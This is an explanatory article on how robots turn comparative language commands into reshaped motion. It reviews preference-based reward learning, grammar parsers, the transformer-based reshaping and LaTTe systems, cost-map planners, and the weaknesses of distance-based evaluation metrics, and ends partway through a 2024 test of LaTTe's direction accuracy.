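# Learning a shared representation of comparative commands and changes in robot motion

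## Comparative commands and how robots acted on them before 2022

A comparative command, such as "go faster" or "lift it higher", asks a robot for more or less of something relative to the motion it has just made. For example, if a robot arm carries a cup of coffee past an open laptop without hitting anything, a person nearby might still say "stay farther from the laptop". Roboticists have worked on turning such commands into changes in motion since at least the 2010s, first with grammars and planning costs, and later with neural networks that learn the link between language and motion from examples.

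The robot has to work out a good deal from this short sentence. It has to recognise that the person wants more distance, rather than a change in speed or height, and it has to know which object on the desk is the laptop. The person hasn't said how much farther away the arm should stay, and ten extra centimetres would fit the words as well as thirty. They also haven't said which part of the path should change. Presumably the arm should still pick up the cup and set it down in the same places, and only swing wide in between.

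A trajectory is a robot's motion, recorded as a sequence. Bucker, Figueredo and colleagues (2022), in *Reshaping Robot Trajectories Using Natural Language Commands*, presented the first transformer (a kind of neural network that processes sequences) to reshape a planned path on command. They wrote the trajectory as a list of waypoints, (x₁, y₁), (x₂, y₂) and so on, each with a position and sometimes a speed. Yang, Jun and colleagues (2024), who trained one space for motions and comparisons in *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback*, used pairs of states and actions instead: what the robot's cameras and joints register at each time step, and the movement it makes next. Bucker and colleagues also specified that a good response obeys the command, keeps the start and the goal, and otherwise stays as close as possible to the original path. Several paths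 can meet that description, so there is no single correct answer for a model to learn.

### Features, rewards and preference comparisons

A feature is a measurable property of a trajectory that a person may care about, such as its speed or its distance to a cup. The features of a trajectory τ form a short list of numbers, θ(τ). A reward function scores trajectories by how well they suit a person's preferences, and the simplest useful one is a weighted sum:

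R(τ) = w·θ(τ)

Here w holds one weight per feature. Katz, Maleki and colleagues (2021) used this form in *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features*, and Yang and colleagues used it for their simulated users. Both sum each feature over the time steps of the motion.

The weights determine which motion a person prefers. Suppose the features are the arm's smallest gap to the laptop in metres and the motion's duration in seconds. Motion A leaves a gap of 0.1 m and takes 4 seconds, while motion B leaves 0.3 m and takes 5 seconds. A cautious person with weights (10, −0.5) scores A at −1 and B at 0.5, so they prefer B. A person in a hurry with weights (10, −3) scores A at −11 and B at −12, so they prefer A.

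A linear reward always favours either more of a feature or less of it, but most people want a robot arm to move at some speed between the slowest and fastest possible. Designers get round this by defining the feature differently. For simulated cars, Katz and colleagues used −(v − 1)² instead of the speed v, so that the feature is highest at the chosen speed, v = 1.

Few people could state their weights if asked. The usual way to get at them is the preference comparison, in which a person sees two trajectories and says which is better. The Bradley-Terry model turns the difference between two reward scores into the probability of each answer:

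P(B preferred to A) = exp R(B) / (exp R(A) + exp R(B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R(B) − R(A))))

The probability of picking a motion depends only on the difference between the two scores. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. The formula therefore allows for mistakes, which are most likely when the two motions are about equally good. In the example, the cautious person picks B 82% of the time and the hurried one 27%. To learn the weights, an algorithm looks for values of w that make the person's actual answers probable.

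However, each answer takes one of two values, so it holds at most one bit of information, a limit that Yang and colleagues give as a main reason to turn to language. It provides the full bit only if both answers were equally likely beforehand. If the algorithm could already predict the answer with 90% confidence, the answer provides 0.47 bits on average, and errors in the person's judgement reduce this further. Identifying one reward function among 1,000 candidates therefore takes at least ten comparisons, and the person has to watch two motions for each. The answer also omits the person's reason for choosing it. Motion B differs from motion A in both its gap and its duration, and nobody can tell from the answer "B" alone which difference decided the choice.

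A sentence can convey more information. *ExTraCT* (Yow, Garg and colleagues, 2024) matches corrections against a hand-written list of eight kinds of change: toward an object or away from it, and up, down, left, right, forward or back. With three objects on the desk, there are twelve possible commands, so a command conveys up to 3.6 bits if the robot identifies it correctly.

### A comparison as a direction

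"Stay farther from the laptop" describes the difference between the motion the arm made and one with a larger gap. In the numbers above, the step from A to B is +0.2 m and +1 second for both people. The cautious person likes this change and the hurried one doesn't, but "farther from the laptop" describes it correctly in both cases. The command specifies a direction in the space of features, and each person's weights determine whether moving in that direction is an improvement.

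The training data of Yang and colleagues rely on this separation. A pair of motions gets the label "move faster" if the second is faster, even if every user wants the robot to move slowly. The phrase indicates a preference only when someone says it as a correction, because we can then assume that the speaker wants the change. Even then, the preference is relative to the motion the person just saw. Someone who says "faster" after a very slow motion may well say "slower" after the next one without contradiction.

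A direction also applies from any starting point. An arm that already keeps 30 cm away doesn't need to change its motion when told "Keep 30 cm away", but it does when told "Farther".

The directions described so far are defined by features that someone chose to measure. Neural networks can provide directions without anyone choosing the features first. An embedding is the vector of numbers a model uses to represent a sentence or a trajectory, and an encoder is the part of the model that produces it from the raw input. To compare two embeddings a and b, researchers often use cosine similarity, a·b / (‖a‖‖b‖), which is the cosine of the angle between them. Regardless of the vectors' lengths, it is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Yow and colleagues use it to find the phrase on their list closest to what the user said.

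Differences between embeddings can carry meaning that nobody deliberately encoded. In *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations*, Mikolov and colleagues (2013) found that each relation between words had a characteristic offset between the vectors that language models had learned for them. For example, subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a result very close to the vector for "queen". The difference between "woman" and "man" represents the male/female relation, and much the same difference separates other male/female word pairs.

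"Faster" could be an offset of this kind between motions. But word vectors are learned from ordinary text, which contains no arm motions. Building such a space for robots requires collecting pairs of motions, labeling them with sentences, and training a model on them.

### Parsing corrections with a grammar

Earlier researchers started from the language of corrections. *Hearing It Right, Doing It Safely* (2026), in its review of earlier work, reports that voice interfaces for assistive arms first limited users to a fixed word list and simple imperatives, which made the interfaces reliable but not very expressive. More ambitious systems parsed the sentence, built a probabilistic graphical model (a network of linked random variables) from its grammatical structure, and searched for the motion that best matched the verb phrase. Because a robot can move in so many ways, the search soon required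 too much computation.

In *A natural language planner interface for mobile manipulators*, Howard, Tellex and Roy (2014) inferred planning constraints instead of whole motions. A constraint defines a goal region, or separates the states the robot may enter from those it may not. Their model, the distributed correspondence graph, finds the most likely set of constraints for a sentence, and a separate planner then searches for a motion that satisfies them. In their experiments, this made language understanding more efficient without reducing accuracy.

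*Real-time natural language corrections for assistive robotic manipulators* (Broad, Arkin and colleagues, 2017) applied the same kind of graph to corrections. According to Yow and colleagues, the method represents a correction by its grammatical structure and uses functions with learned weights to tie the phrases to features of the scene and the context. Each feature represents a cost or a constraint, which a motion planner then optimizes. The method would handle the laptop command roughly as follows. The grammar splits the sentence into an action phrase, "stay farther", and a noun phrase, "the laptop". The graph links the noun phrase to an object on the desk, and the action phrase to a cost for being near that object. The planner then computes a new path that keeps the total cost low.

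This design has two advantages. The costs are explicit, so an engineer can in principle check whether the robot misinterpreted the sentence or interpreted it correctly and planned badly. The planner also computes each path afresh, so rearranging the desk need not cause problems.

Wording causes the trouble, because people can ask for the same change in many ways. The phrase list that Yow and colleagues wrote for their own system has nine entries for a higher path alone, including "move higher", "stay on the upper part" and "up". A user who wants more room around an object may say "increase distance to" it, "keep a bigger distance from" it, or just "avoid" it, which contains no comparative. One pattern can also have two meanings. "Move further away from table" is listed under height, while the same words with any other object concern the distance to that object. A fixed grammar needs a rule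 for every such construction, and weights that fit one construction may help little with the next.

Yow and colleagues conclude that the fixed grammatical structure of Broad and colleagues' method limits how far the method generalizes. That seems right given the design, but they give no failure rate, because they compared their own system with a later neural one instead. Bucker and colleagues had made a broader criticism in 2022, that most language interfaces at the time required rigid templates with a fixed set of targets and commands.

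### Learning a feature from comparisons alone

In the parsing methods and most work on preference comparisons, researchers wrote the features by hand and the algorithm learned only the weights. Katz and colleagues aimed to learn a feature as well as the weights, without using language.

The experiments used a driving simulator from earlier studies. A red car moves from the right-hand lane to the middle one, in the same way every time, and the person chooses between two motions for a blue car nearby. Four hand-written features describe the blue car: how well it keeps to a lane, how well it keeps its speed, its heading, and how well it avoids the red car. In the earlier studies, people's weights on such features were similar, and the best motions under those weights were almost indistinguishable. The features were probably too coarse to tell drivers apart, though all drivers may want the same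 thing.

The fifth feature was the output of a small neural network. At each time step, the network took four numbers (the blue car's sideways position, heading and speed, and its distance to the red car), passed them through one hidden layer of 100 units and produced a single value between −1 and 1. The network was a small encoder, and this value was its embedding. The reward was still linear in the features, with the learned feature added as one more term in the weighted sum.

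To collect data, the algorithm kept a probability distribution over the weights of the four hand-written features and updated it after each answer with the Bradley-Terry formula. For the next question it looked for two sets of weights, w₁ and w₂, that were both plausible and far apart, by maximizing

p(w₁) p(w₂) + μ‖w₁ − w₂‖

where μ sets how much the distance counts. It then showed the person the best motion it could find under each. Katz and colleagues preferred this to picking the most informative pair, because the most informative pairs could be absurd. One of them offered a choice between a car that crashed into the other repeatedly and a car that left the road and drove backwards.

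After collecting the answers, they trained the network and the weights together to raise the probability of the person's choices under the formula. They updated the network's parameters on every pass through the data but the weights only on every twentieth pass, because the weights started from good estimates.

Fifteen licensed drivers each answered 100 comparisons that the algorithm chose for them, 70 for training and 30 for validation. They then answered 75 test comparisons, which were the same for everyone. For each driver, the team trained 40 networks and kept the five that did best on validation. The extra learned feature raised prediction accuracy by between 2% and 21% for 14 of the 15 drivers. The exception was the driver whose answers the four hand-written features already predicted best. A second learned feature was redundant.

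With the hand-written features alone, the model's best motion out of 10,000 candidates was nearly the same for every driver except one, an outlier who had often chosen cars that drove backwards. With the learned feature, the best motions varied between drivers, and they stayed on the road and avoided collisions for everyone except the driver whose predictions had not improved.

The network learned a feature that combined several properties. For one driver, its value peaked when the car pointed straight down the road and dropped near the red car and outside the lanes. This value was the same ahead of the red car as behind it because the inputs included only the distance between the two cars. When the researchers added an input for whether the lengthwise gap was growing or shrinking, this driver's network came to favour the place in front, though the extra input did not have the same effect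 for everyone. A learned feature can reflect only what its inputs contain, and the motions people were shown limited it further. Every pair came from weights on the four hand-written features, so a property that never varied in those motions could not influence anyone's answers.

Seventy training answers, each a choice between two motions, provide at most 70 bits of information. For most drivers, that was enough to learn one useful feature. But the feature has no name and mixes heading, lane and distance, so a driver who wants more room beside the red car can only ask for it by continuing to choose between pairs of motions until the weights shift.

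## March 2022: a transformer that reshapes a planned path

Bucker and colleagues let people use a sentence to ask a robot for more room. Their system does trajectory reshaping, which means changing an existing path to follow a command instead of planning a new one. Any motion planner can supply the original path, as long as the path reaches the goal without hitting anything.

The team wrote the task as a single function for a network to learn:

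ξ_mod = f(ξ_o, L, O)

Here ξ_o is the original path, L the command, O the list of objects in the scene, and ξ_mod the new path. Each path had 100 waypoints with x and y coordinates. A successor added height and speed in August 2022. Each object had a position and a text label such as "glass". The model received no images, so something else had to find and name the objects.

### From a sentence to waypoints

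Two pretrained encoders process the language. The team froze both, so their weights stayed fixed while the rest of the network trained. The first is BERT, a 2018 language model trained on a very large body of text. It turns the command into a vector of 768 numbers, and the rest of the network has to infer from that vector what kind of change the user wants and how much.

The second encoder, CLIP, helps to identify the object. Its developers trained it on 400 million captioned images from the internet so that an image and a fitting caption get similar embeddings, as Bucker (2022) explains in *Multimodal Trajectory Refiner Using Natural Language Interventions*, a master's thesis on the project. The flat model uses only the text half of CLIP, which embeds the command and every object label. It then computes the cosine similarity between the command and each label. For "stay away from the wine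 glass" on a table with a glass, a bottle and a phone, this gives three similarities, and the glass should have the highest. The model appends all the similarities to BERT's 768 numbers, without selecting an object at this stage, and converts the result into a vector of 256 numbers.

The network processes the geometry separately. A waypoint is only two numbers, so the network first multiplies it by a learned matrix to get a longer vector. Bucker and colleagues took this step from *Transformer Networks for Trajectory Forecasting* (2020), which used it to predict where people would walk next. The network multiplies the object positions by the same matrix. A transformer encoder with two blocks then processes the waypoints and objects together. Each block uses attention to update every item's vector with a weighted mix of the others. The vector for waypoint 40 can therefore gain information about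 both the bottle beside it and waypoint 90 in a single step.

A second transformer, the decoder, has four blocks and generates the new path. It takes the language vector, the geometry vectors and the waypoints generated so far, and outputs the coordinates of the next waypoint, repeating until the path is complete. On *robot language*, Microsoft's web page about the project, the team compares the procedure to machine translation, where a decoder generates a German sentence word by word, using the English one as input. A drawback is that a misplaced waypoint becomes part of the input for all the later ones.

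The team also removed layer normalization, a standard step that rescales the numbers inside a transformer to a common range. In trials, the network preserved the geometry better without it, probably because absolute position matters more on a table than in a sentence.

To train the network, Bucker and colleagues showed it examples with a known target path and penalized the distance between predicted and target waypoints. Their penalty was the Huber loss. For an error e and a threshold δ, it is

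½e² if |e| ≤ δ, and δ(|e| − ½δ) otherwise.

The loss grows with the square of small errors but only linearly with large ones. With δ = 1, an error of 0.1 adds 0.005 to the loss, and an error of 3 adds 2.5 instead of the 4.5 that a purely quadratic loss would give. This way, a few waypoints that are far off can't dominate training.

The team trained the network in two stages. In the first, they rotated and rescaled the scenes at random, so that the training data showed each problem in many positions. In the second, they turned every scene so that the path ran from the lower left corner to the upper right, and trained the network further on these aligned scenes. With the paths aligned, the network doesn't have to learn the same correction separately for every direction of travel.

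### Ten thousand synthetic corrections

Nobody had a large collection of robot paths with spoken corrections, so the team wrote a program to generate 10,000 examples. For each one, the program placed objects at random and computed an original path with A*, a search algorithm that finds a short route around obstacles. It then produced the target path with CHOMP, a planner that adjusts a starting path step by step to reduce a weighted sum of penalties. The program changed the weights to suit the command. For "further away from the bottle", it would increase the weight of the penalty for being near the bottle.

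The sentences came from a graph of phrases, which Bucker describes in the thesis. The program walked through the graph at random and collected a phrase at each node. The nodes also contained the settings for the path change, so each sentence came with a matching change.

A command could ask for a path closer to an object or further from it, or to its left, right, front or back. Words such as "a bit", "much" and "very" set the degree, which made about two dozen different changes possible. The team took a thousand object names from ImageNet, a collection of labeled photographs.

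The targets come from explicit edits to a cost function, much like those that the earlier grammar-based systems passed to their planners. The network learns to imitate the result of such an edit without computing a cost. It also reproduces tendencies of CHOMP. When Bucker and colleagues gave it a series of commands in one fixed scene, stronger wording moved the path further, but the network limited changes toward the object, which would have been unsafe. It had no explicit rule for this, and presumably learned it from target paths that kept clear of objects.

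### The bet on pretrained text encoders

Real users won't limit themselves to two dozen changes phrased the way the generator phrases them. Bucker and colleagues' key hypothesis was that they wouldn't have to. BERT and CLIP had already learned from huge amounts of text which words and sentences mean similar things, so the encoders would supply the vocabulary that the training data lacked. Suppose the network has learned how to respond to "stay further away from the vase", and a user says "keep well clear of the vase". If BERT gives the two sentences similar embeddings, the decoder should change the path in a similar way.

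The network seems more likely to generalize to new objects than to new phrases for changes. An object's name reaches the decoder partly as a similarity score, so the decoder can learn a general rule that the user means the object with the highest score. That rule also works for an object absent from the training data, provided CLIP ranks the object's label first. The kind of change has no such score, so the decoder has to infer "closer" or "further" from the 768 numbers, which it learned to do from a handful of phrases.

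To test the hypothesis, the team gave the trained model commands containing words that weren't in its training data. A figure shows examples in which the new paths follow the commands, but the team didn't report a success rate or how many commands they tried. Bucker's thesis reprints the figure, also without a rate, and measures performance on free wording only for the successor. The figure proves that the model can handle some new words, but we can't infer how often from selected examples.

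In 2022 there were already reasons to doubt that the approach would work. It needs synonyms to lie close together in the embedding space and opposites to lie far enough apart for the decoder to separate them. Models that learn from text are good at placing synonyms together but worse at separating opposites. *Intuitive Contrasting Map for Antonym Embeddings* (2020) explains that these models give similar vectors to words that occur in similar contexts, and "fast" and "slow" occur in nearly the same ones. BERT also had trouble with "not". In 2020, Ettinger had it complete simple sentences about what category a thing belongs to, and it gave the same completions when "not" was added. Two years later, Leung and colleagues used BERT-based measures to compare 20 sentences with their negations, and the measures rated the pairs as very similar. *This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language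 Generation Systems* (2023) reviews both studies.

A network can still learn to distinguish opposite commands whose embeddings are similar. The antonym study also found that ordinary word vectors contain some information that separates opposites, and a network can learn to amplify a small difference if it is consistent, as it probably is when the training data contains only a few fixed phrases. But new phrasings change the embeddings in other ways, and the decoder hasn't been trained to separate those changes from the difference between "closer" and "further". Maurya et al. (2025), in *OVITA*, list similar embeddings for opposite commands among the limitations that led them to build a different kind of system.

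Fine-tuning BERT, or training its weights along with the rest of the model, might have helped. Kassner and Schütze found that BERT gave correct completions after they fine-tuned it on a negation task. But fine-tuning on two dozen changes could also make the encoder work only for those exact phrases, which is the reason Bucker gives for freezing the encoders in the successor. Freezing preserves the encoder's ability to match synonyms, but also its difficulty in telling opposites apart. Without a success rate on new wordings, there was no way to judge whether this trade-off was worthwhile.

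### Losses on the test paths

On test examples from the same generator, the transformer reached a loss of 0.002, compared with 0.0051 for copying the original path unchanged. A simpler, fully connected network, which took all the inputs as one long vector and output all the waypoints at once, reached 0.0025. The team trained 64 versions of this network and reported the best. It had 2.4 million parameters, while the transformer had 10.6 million. Bucker and colleagues write that transformers improved performance drastically, which seems overstated for a drop in loss from 0.0025 to 0.002.

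The loss is also hard to translate into behavior. The errors are small enough that they probably fall in the squared part of the Huber loss. If so, a loss of 0.002 means that the typical error was about 63% as large as the error from doing nothing. Very different models could get that score. One could move every path in the right direction, but only 37% of the way to the target. Another could match nine targets out of ten exactly and, on the tenth, move the path by the right amount in the wrong direction:

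0.1 × 2² × 0.0051 ≈ 0.002

A user would find the first model too cautious and the second dangerous. The loss also penalizes any path that differs from CHOMP's, even one that follows the command just as well. A count of how often the path moved in the right direction would have settled the question, but the paper doesn't report one.

### Ten people and a robot bartender

In the user study, a seven-joint Panda arm carried a bottle of wine across a one-metre-square table to pour it into a cocktail shaker. The planned path came dangerously close to a tower of crystal glasses, and participants had to make it safer. Markers tracked the objects' positions. The model worked only in the horizontal plane, so the robot kept the heights of its original path.

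In ten interviews, the team compared four ways of correcting the path. People could give a command in words, guide the arm by hand, draw a new path on an overhead view of the table, or program the weights for obstacle avoidance with keyboard and mouse. The last three columns give participants' ratings, apparently out of 100.

| Method | Average attempts | Success rate | Average time | Ease of use | Safety | Predictability |
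|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 1.33 | 100% | 81 s | 92 | 92 | 72 |
| Hand guiding | 1.78 | 56% | 139 s | 88 | 88 | 96 |
| Drawing | 1.89 | 65% | 120 s | 74 | 100 | 88 |
| Programming | 4.00 | 92% | 284 s | 58 | 82 | 48 |

Language was the fastest method and the only one without failures. People also rated it the easiest and most natural. They were as satisfied with the final motion as after guiding the arm by hand (90 for both).

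The 64.7% success rate for drawing must count attempts rather than people, perhaps 11 out of 17, because with ten participants a share of people would be a multiple of 10%. If every language attempt succeeded, it is hard to explain why people averaged 1.33 of them, unless some wanted a further change after a motion that already counted as a success. Bucker and colleagues attribute the failures in drawing and hand guiding to motions that the robot's joints couldn't carry out, so the success rate seems to measure mainly whether the arm could execute the new path. A model that shifts an existing, workable path has an advantage on that measure, whether or not it understands language well.

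The study also used only one scene and one sensible correction, to stay further from the glasses, which is a kind of change the training data covered thoroughly. It supports the claim that a sentence is a quick and comfortable way to ask for such a change, but it provides little evidence about unusual wordings or other tasks.

Language scored clearly worse on predictability, with 72 against 96 for hand guiding and 88 for drawing. The team explains that people who guide or draw directly control the final path, while somebody who gives a command has to wait and see how far the network moves it. Programming the weights scored only 48. People could set the weights exactly, but they apparently couldn't foresee what path would result.

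### Learning the cost and leaving the path to a planner

One month later, Sharma, Sundaralingam and colleagues (2022), in *Correcting Robot Plans with Natural Language Feedback*, instead split the work between a network and a planner. The network turns the sentence into a cost map, which assigns a number to every point on the table, and passes the map to the planner rather than producing waypoints itself. Broad and colleagues had also translated corrections into costs and constraints for a planner, but engineers had to design the set of constraints by hand. Sharma and colleagues trained a network to produce the map directly.

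The planner minimizes a sum of three terms:

C = C_task + C_base + C_language

The first term pulls the robot toward its goal, and the second keeps it within its limits and away from collisions. The third comes from the command and is the product of a map of costs and a mask of zeros and ones that marks where those costs apply. The mask also determines how the planner treats the command. If the mask covers the whole table, as for "go slower" or "stay away from the bottle", the planner adds the command as a lasting constraint. If it covers only a strip, as for "go to the left of the bottle", the planner sets the original goal aside, follows the strip to its end, and then resumes the original task.

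For each of the two maps, the team trained a network on an overhead picture of the table, the robot's position and the sentence. A frozen CLIP model encodes the picture and the sentence into 512 numbers each. The team trained only the U-Net that runs alongside it, an image network that shrinks a picture to a compact code and then expands it into a map with the same layout. When the U-Net didn't receive the picture, the system succeeded 33% of the time, compared with 69% for the full design. That was no better than giving the system no picture, evidently because CLIP's encoding of the image contained too little detail about where things were.

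For training, the team simulated 100 tables, each with two of four grocery items: a box of crackers, a bottle of bleach, a can of Spam and a bottle of mustard. They generated the sentences from templates. For commands with a destination, the program made the cost fall steadily along a successful path toward the goal. For "stay away", it made the cost fall with distance from the object's centre.

The planner alone failed on 6.4% of the simulated problems, usually because it ran into a dead end that it could leave only by moving away from the goal for a while. With one sentence from a person, it solved 81% of these failed problems, and a second sentence raised this to 93%. When the sentence was the planner's only information about where to go, the robot succeeded on all speed commands and 95% of "stay away" commands, but on only 45% of commands to go to the left of an object. Its success rate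 on long paths to the left of an object was 12%.

Unlike the Munich and Microsoft team, Sharma and colleagues also counted successes on new wordings. They gave a real arm 20 commands with phrases and object names that weren't in the templates, and 17 worked. All 15 trials with new objects in the background succeeded, as did 14 of 15 with familiar objects in new poses. Of 10 objects that the network had never seen, commands worked for only four (cups, a plate, a fork and a ketchup bottle) and failed for a screwdriver, a candle, a book, a banana, a pepper can and a pen. Four training objects were apparently too few for the network to learn how to find any named object in a picture. Bucker and colleagues avoided this problem by giving their model the objects' positions.

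The result of 17 out of 20 is encouraging for pretrained text encoders, but the new wordings mostly varied how people referred to the objects, which is an easier test than varying the comparison itself. The team doesn't report a separate test of new ways to say "closer" or "further".

An engineer can inspect a cost map visually and see the causes of most failures, which were gaps in the mask or a few wrong pixels along the path. The map also reveals ambiguity by showing a path to each of two identical objects on the table. However, the planner offers limited protection against collisions. On the real arm, it checked only for collisions with the table and relied on the learned costs to keep the robot away from objects.

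The design also fits comparative commands less closely than trajectory reshaping does. None of the three cost terms depends on the motion the person has just seen, so the planner can change the rest of the path when it computes a new one. In the training data, the speed map contains one of only three codes, for speeding up, slowing down or no request, so "a bit slower" would have the same code as "much slower".

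## August 2022: adding height, speed and pictures of objects

The March model could shift a path sideways on a table, but it couldn't raise the path or slow the robot down, so it couldn't follow common corrections such as "higher" and "slower". In August 2022 the same group released a successor, LaTTe (Language Trajectory Transformer), and presented it the following year at ICRA, a robotics conference. *LATTE* (Bucker, Figueredo and colleagues, 2023) kept the frozen BERT and CLIP encoders and the encoder-decoder design, but changed the network's inputs, outputs and training data.

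Each waypoint now has four numbers, (x, y, z, v), where z is the height and v the speed. "Go slower" can lower v along the whole path without changing the positions. "Slow down when next to the table" should lower v only for the waypoints near the table.

The network takes a list of positions and speeds and outputs a changed list, which the robot's own controller follows. The format therefore doesn't depend on the type of robot, and Microsoft shows LaTTe reshaping paths for robot arms, drones and a six-legged walking robot. However, the network doesn't account for what a particular robot can physically do, so a later step has to check that the robot can follow the new path.

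### Pictures instead of names

The March system needed a text label for every object, whereas LaTTe uses a picture of each one. In practice, an off-the-shelf detector would find each object in the camera image and crop it out, and CLIP would embed the crops. LaTTe can then compare a picture of a glass with the sentence "stay away from the glass", much as the March system compared the word "glass" with that sentence. This means the detector no longer has to name the glass correctly, although it still has to find it.

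The team again used object names from ImageNet for training, and collected several pictures of each object through Bing's image search. Names can still replace the pictures if necessary. Yow and colleagues gave CLIP the objects' names when they tested LaTTe in simulated scenes without pictures.

A picture helps identify an object, but LaTTe still receives the object's location as a single point, which approximates a cup much better than a table. *GELATO* (Huang, Gong and colleagues, 2025), which shares an author with LaTTe, tested a separate system that also treated objects as points. Told to "move close to the book", the robot arm hit the book. Told to get closer to the table, the system lowered the path only near the table's centre. LaTTe has no more information about an object's size than that system had.

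### A hundred thousand examples from force fields

The team made the new target paths with force fields instead of the CHOMP planner. A force field assigns a push to every point in space. For "go to the left", the push can be the same everywhere. For "stay further away from the sofa", the push points away from the sofa, so nearby waypoints move outward. A speed command changes the waypoints' speed, v, instead of their position.

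Computing a push takes much less work than planning a path, which presumably made it easier to generate 100,000 examples, ten times as many as in March. However, unlike CHOMP, which was used for the March targets, the push calculation doesn't account for nearby objects, so a push toward an object doesn't by itself stop at the object's surface.

Each command specifies a move in a fixed direction (such as up or left), a change of speed, or a change in the distance to an object. This list seems to leave out "to the left of the bottle", which the March generator had included. When Yow and colleagues removed the speed commands from the dataset, 65,261 examples remained, so about 35% of the data concerns speed.

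The sentences still come from templates. Examples include "Drive a lot closer to the meat market" and the ungrammatical "Stay very closer to the Egyptian cat". Maurya et al. point out that each sentence contains only one instruction, from a fixed vocabulary, and that the templates don't give precise distances. The network therefore had no training on "go left by 20 centimetres" or "go left and slow down". The additional examples gave it more paths, scenes and objects to learn from, but few new ways of phrasing a command.

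### How much of the path should change

People who agree on what "Stay at a larger distance from the cup" means can still expect different paths. Maurya et al. note that one person wants a small detour around the cup, while another wants the whole path to shift. In the March model, only the sentence and the scene determined how much of the path changed. LaTTe has a separate setting for this, called the locality factor.

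Each example in the dataset has its own value of this factor, and the average is 0.3. For a new command, someone has to choose the value before running the model. Yow and colleagues used 0.3 in their user studies, and Maurya et al. used 0.5 in theirs. Users can widen or narrow a change by adjusting the factor, without retraining the model.

It also makes the generated examples easier than real use. When Yow and colleagues ran LaTTe on its own dataset, they gave the network the value stored with each example, which specifies how far along the path the correct change extends. A person who says "further from the cup" doesn't provide that number and may not know it exists.

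After the network produces a new path, a final step enforces the constraints. It moves each waypoint from its original position toward its new one, stopping early if going further would violate a constraint. For example, if a waypoint starts 20 cm above the table, the network places it at 2 cm, and the lowest permitted height is 5 cm, the waypoint stops at 5 cm. If the original path met the constraints, every waypoint has at least one permitted position, its original one.

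The step can also block good changes. If a permitted place lies on the far side of a vase, a waypoint moving toward it will stop in front of the vase. Neighbouring waypoints may have a clear route past, which would leave a sharp bend in the path.

### Errors against the target paths

The team compared LaTTe's paths with the generator's targets using measures such as dynamic time warping distance, which measures how far apart two paths are after their timing has been matched. The algorithm pairs each waypoint of one path with one or more waypoints of the other, in order, and finds the pairing with the smallest total distance. Two paths of the same shape can then score close to zero even if one has more waypoints at the beginning and the other has more at the end. This makes it a better measure of shape than comparing the two paths' first waypoints, then their second, and so on.

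When Yow and colleagues made the same comparison on the dataset without its speed commands, LaTTe's paths were 3.41 from the targets on average. The distance was 3.75 for commands about an object and 3.08 for moves in a fixed direction. These numbers are hard to judge without knowing how far the original paths were from the targets. That distance could be quite small, since a good response leaves most of the path as it was.

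### Why a small distance doesn't mean obedience

A path's distance from the target path can't show whether the robot obeyed. Suppose an arm passes 20 cm to the left of a cup, and somebody says "stay farther from the cup". The path has five waypoints, 20 cm apart, and only the middle three can move, toward or away from the cup. In the generator's target path, those three are 5 cm farther from the cup. The table gives the time warping distances for four possible paths, all in centimetres.

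| Path | Smallest gap to the cup | Distance from the original | Distance from the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, unchanged | 20 | 0 | 15 |
| Target | 25 | 15 | 0 |
| 5 cm toward the cup | 15 | 15 | 30 |
| 15 cm away from the cup | 35 | 45 | 30 |

The target and the path that moves toward the cup are both 15 from the original, but on opposite sides of it, so the distance a path has moved doesn't show whether it moved the right way. Distance from the target doesn't show this either. The last two paths are both 30 from the target, although one obeys the command and the other does the opposite. The unchanged path is closer to the target than either, so this measure would rank it above a path that obeys the command but leaves more room than the generator had planned.

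Averages over many examples have the same weakness, so we can't tell from LaTTe's average of 3.41 how many of its paths went the wrong way.

Yow and colleagues raised both parts of this objection in 2024. They argued that the time warping distance can stay small when a path moves in the wrong direction, and that comparing a path with a single target doesn't account for other paths that would have satisfied the command. Maurya et al. made the same point about squared error and relied on people's ratings instead.

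The problem also comes up outside trajectory reshaping. *EmbodiedWorld-200K* (2026), a dataset for agents that follow instructions to move through a scene, uses a time warping score that penalizes a valid alternative route to the same destination. It therefore also reports the distance between the agent's endpoint and the correct one. That distance wouldn't help here, because all four paths in the table start and end in the same places.

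A more direct test compares the new path with the original on the property that the command mentions. For an object command, Huang and colleagues take the five waypoints closest to the object and check whether their average distance to it has grown or shrunk. They check direction and speed commands in similar ways, and Yow and colleagues applied their own direction test to LaTTe in 2024. These tests are also incomplete, because a path passes if it moves just one millimetre farther from the cup, and might pass even if it makes a pointless loop somewhere else. Checking that the property changed in the right direction, then measuring how much the rest of the path changed, would cover both requirements of trajectory reshaping.

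### Ratings and unclear commands

People can judge whether a path follows a command without comparing it to a target. Huang and colleagues collected 400 ratings of reshaped paths, on a scale from 1 to 5, from ten non-expert volunteers. LaTTe received notably lower ratings than their own system, especially on tasks with several freely worded commands. Since LaTTe's training examples contained only one instruction each, the result doesn't show whether it had trouble with new wordings or with several commands at once.

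Moving the path the wrong way is a more serious error for a model than hardly moving it, because it can bring the arm closer to the object the user was worried about. If the path hardly changes, the user can repeat the command or say "much farther".

Training on target paths can itself make changes too small. Suppose a network can't determine from a sentence's embedding whether the target lies 10 cm to one side or the other, and both are equally likely. Moving the path 10 cm to either side gives a squared error of 0 half the time and 400 cm² otherwise, or 200 cm² on average, while leaving the path where it is always gives 100 cm². A network trained to reduce squared error will therefore tend to move the path too little when a command is unclear. This is safer than guessing, but the user can't tell whether the model misinterpreted the command or interpreted it correctly and made too small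 a change.

People may also ask for things that LaTTe never learned to do, such as stopping for a moment. A better text encoder would help with a new word for "farther", but it wouldn't enable the decoder to make a kind of change that was missing from all 100,000 examples.

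## January 2024: a test finds that the model often moves the wrong way

In January 2024, Yow and colleagues published a test that LaTTe had lacked, which checked whether each path changed in the direction the command asked for. They ran LaTTe on 65,261 examples from its own dataset, excluding only the speed commands. The path changed in the right direction for 92.64% of commands such as "go left", but for only 53.48% of commands about the distance to an object, where chance would give 50%.

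For an object command, the team compared the object's distance to the closest waypoint on the original path with its distance to the closest waypoint on the new one. After "stay further away", the new distance had to be larger. A command like "go up" has no object to measure from, so the team shifted copies of the original path up or down by various amounts and found the copy with the smallest dynamic time warping distance to LaTTe's path. If that copy was above the original, LaTTe had moved the path the right way.

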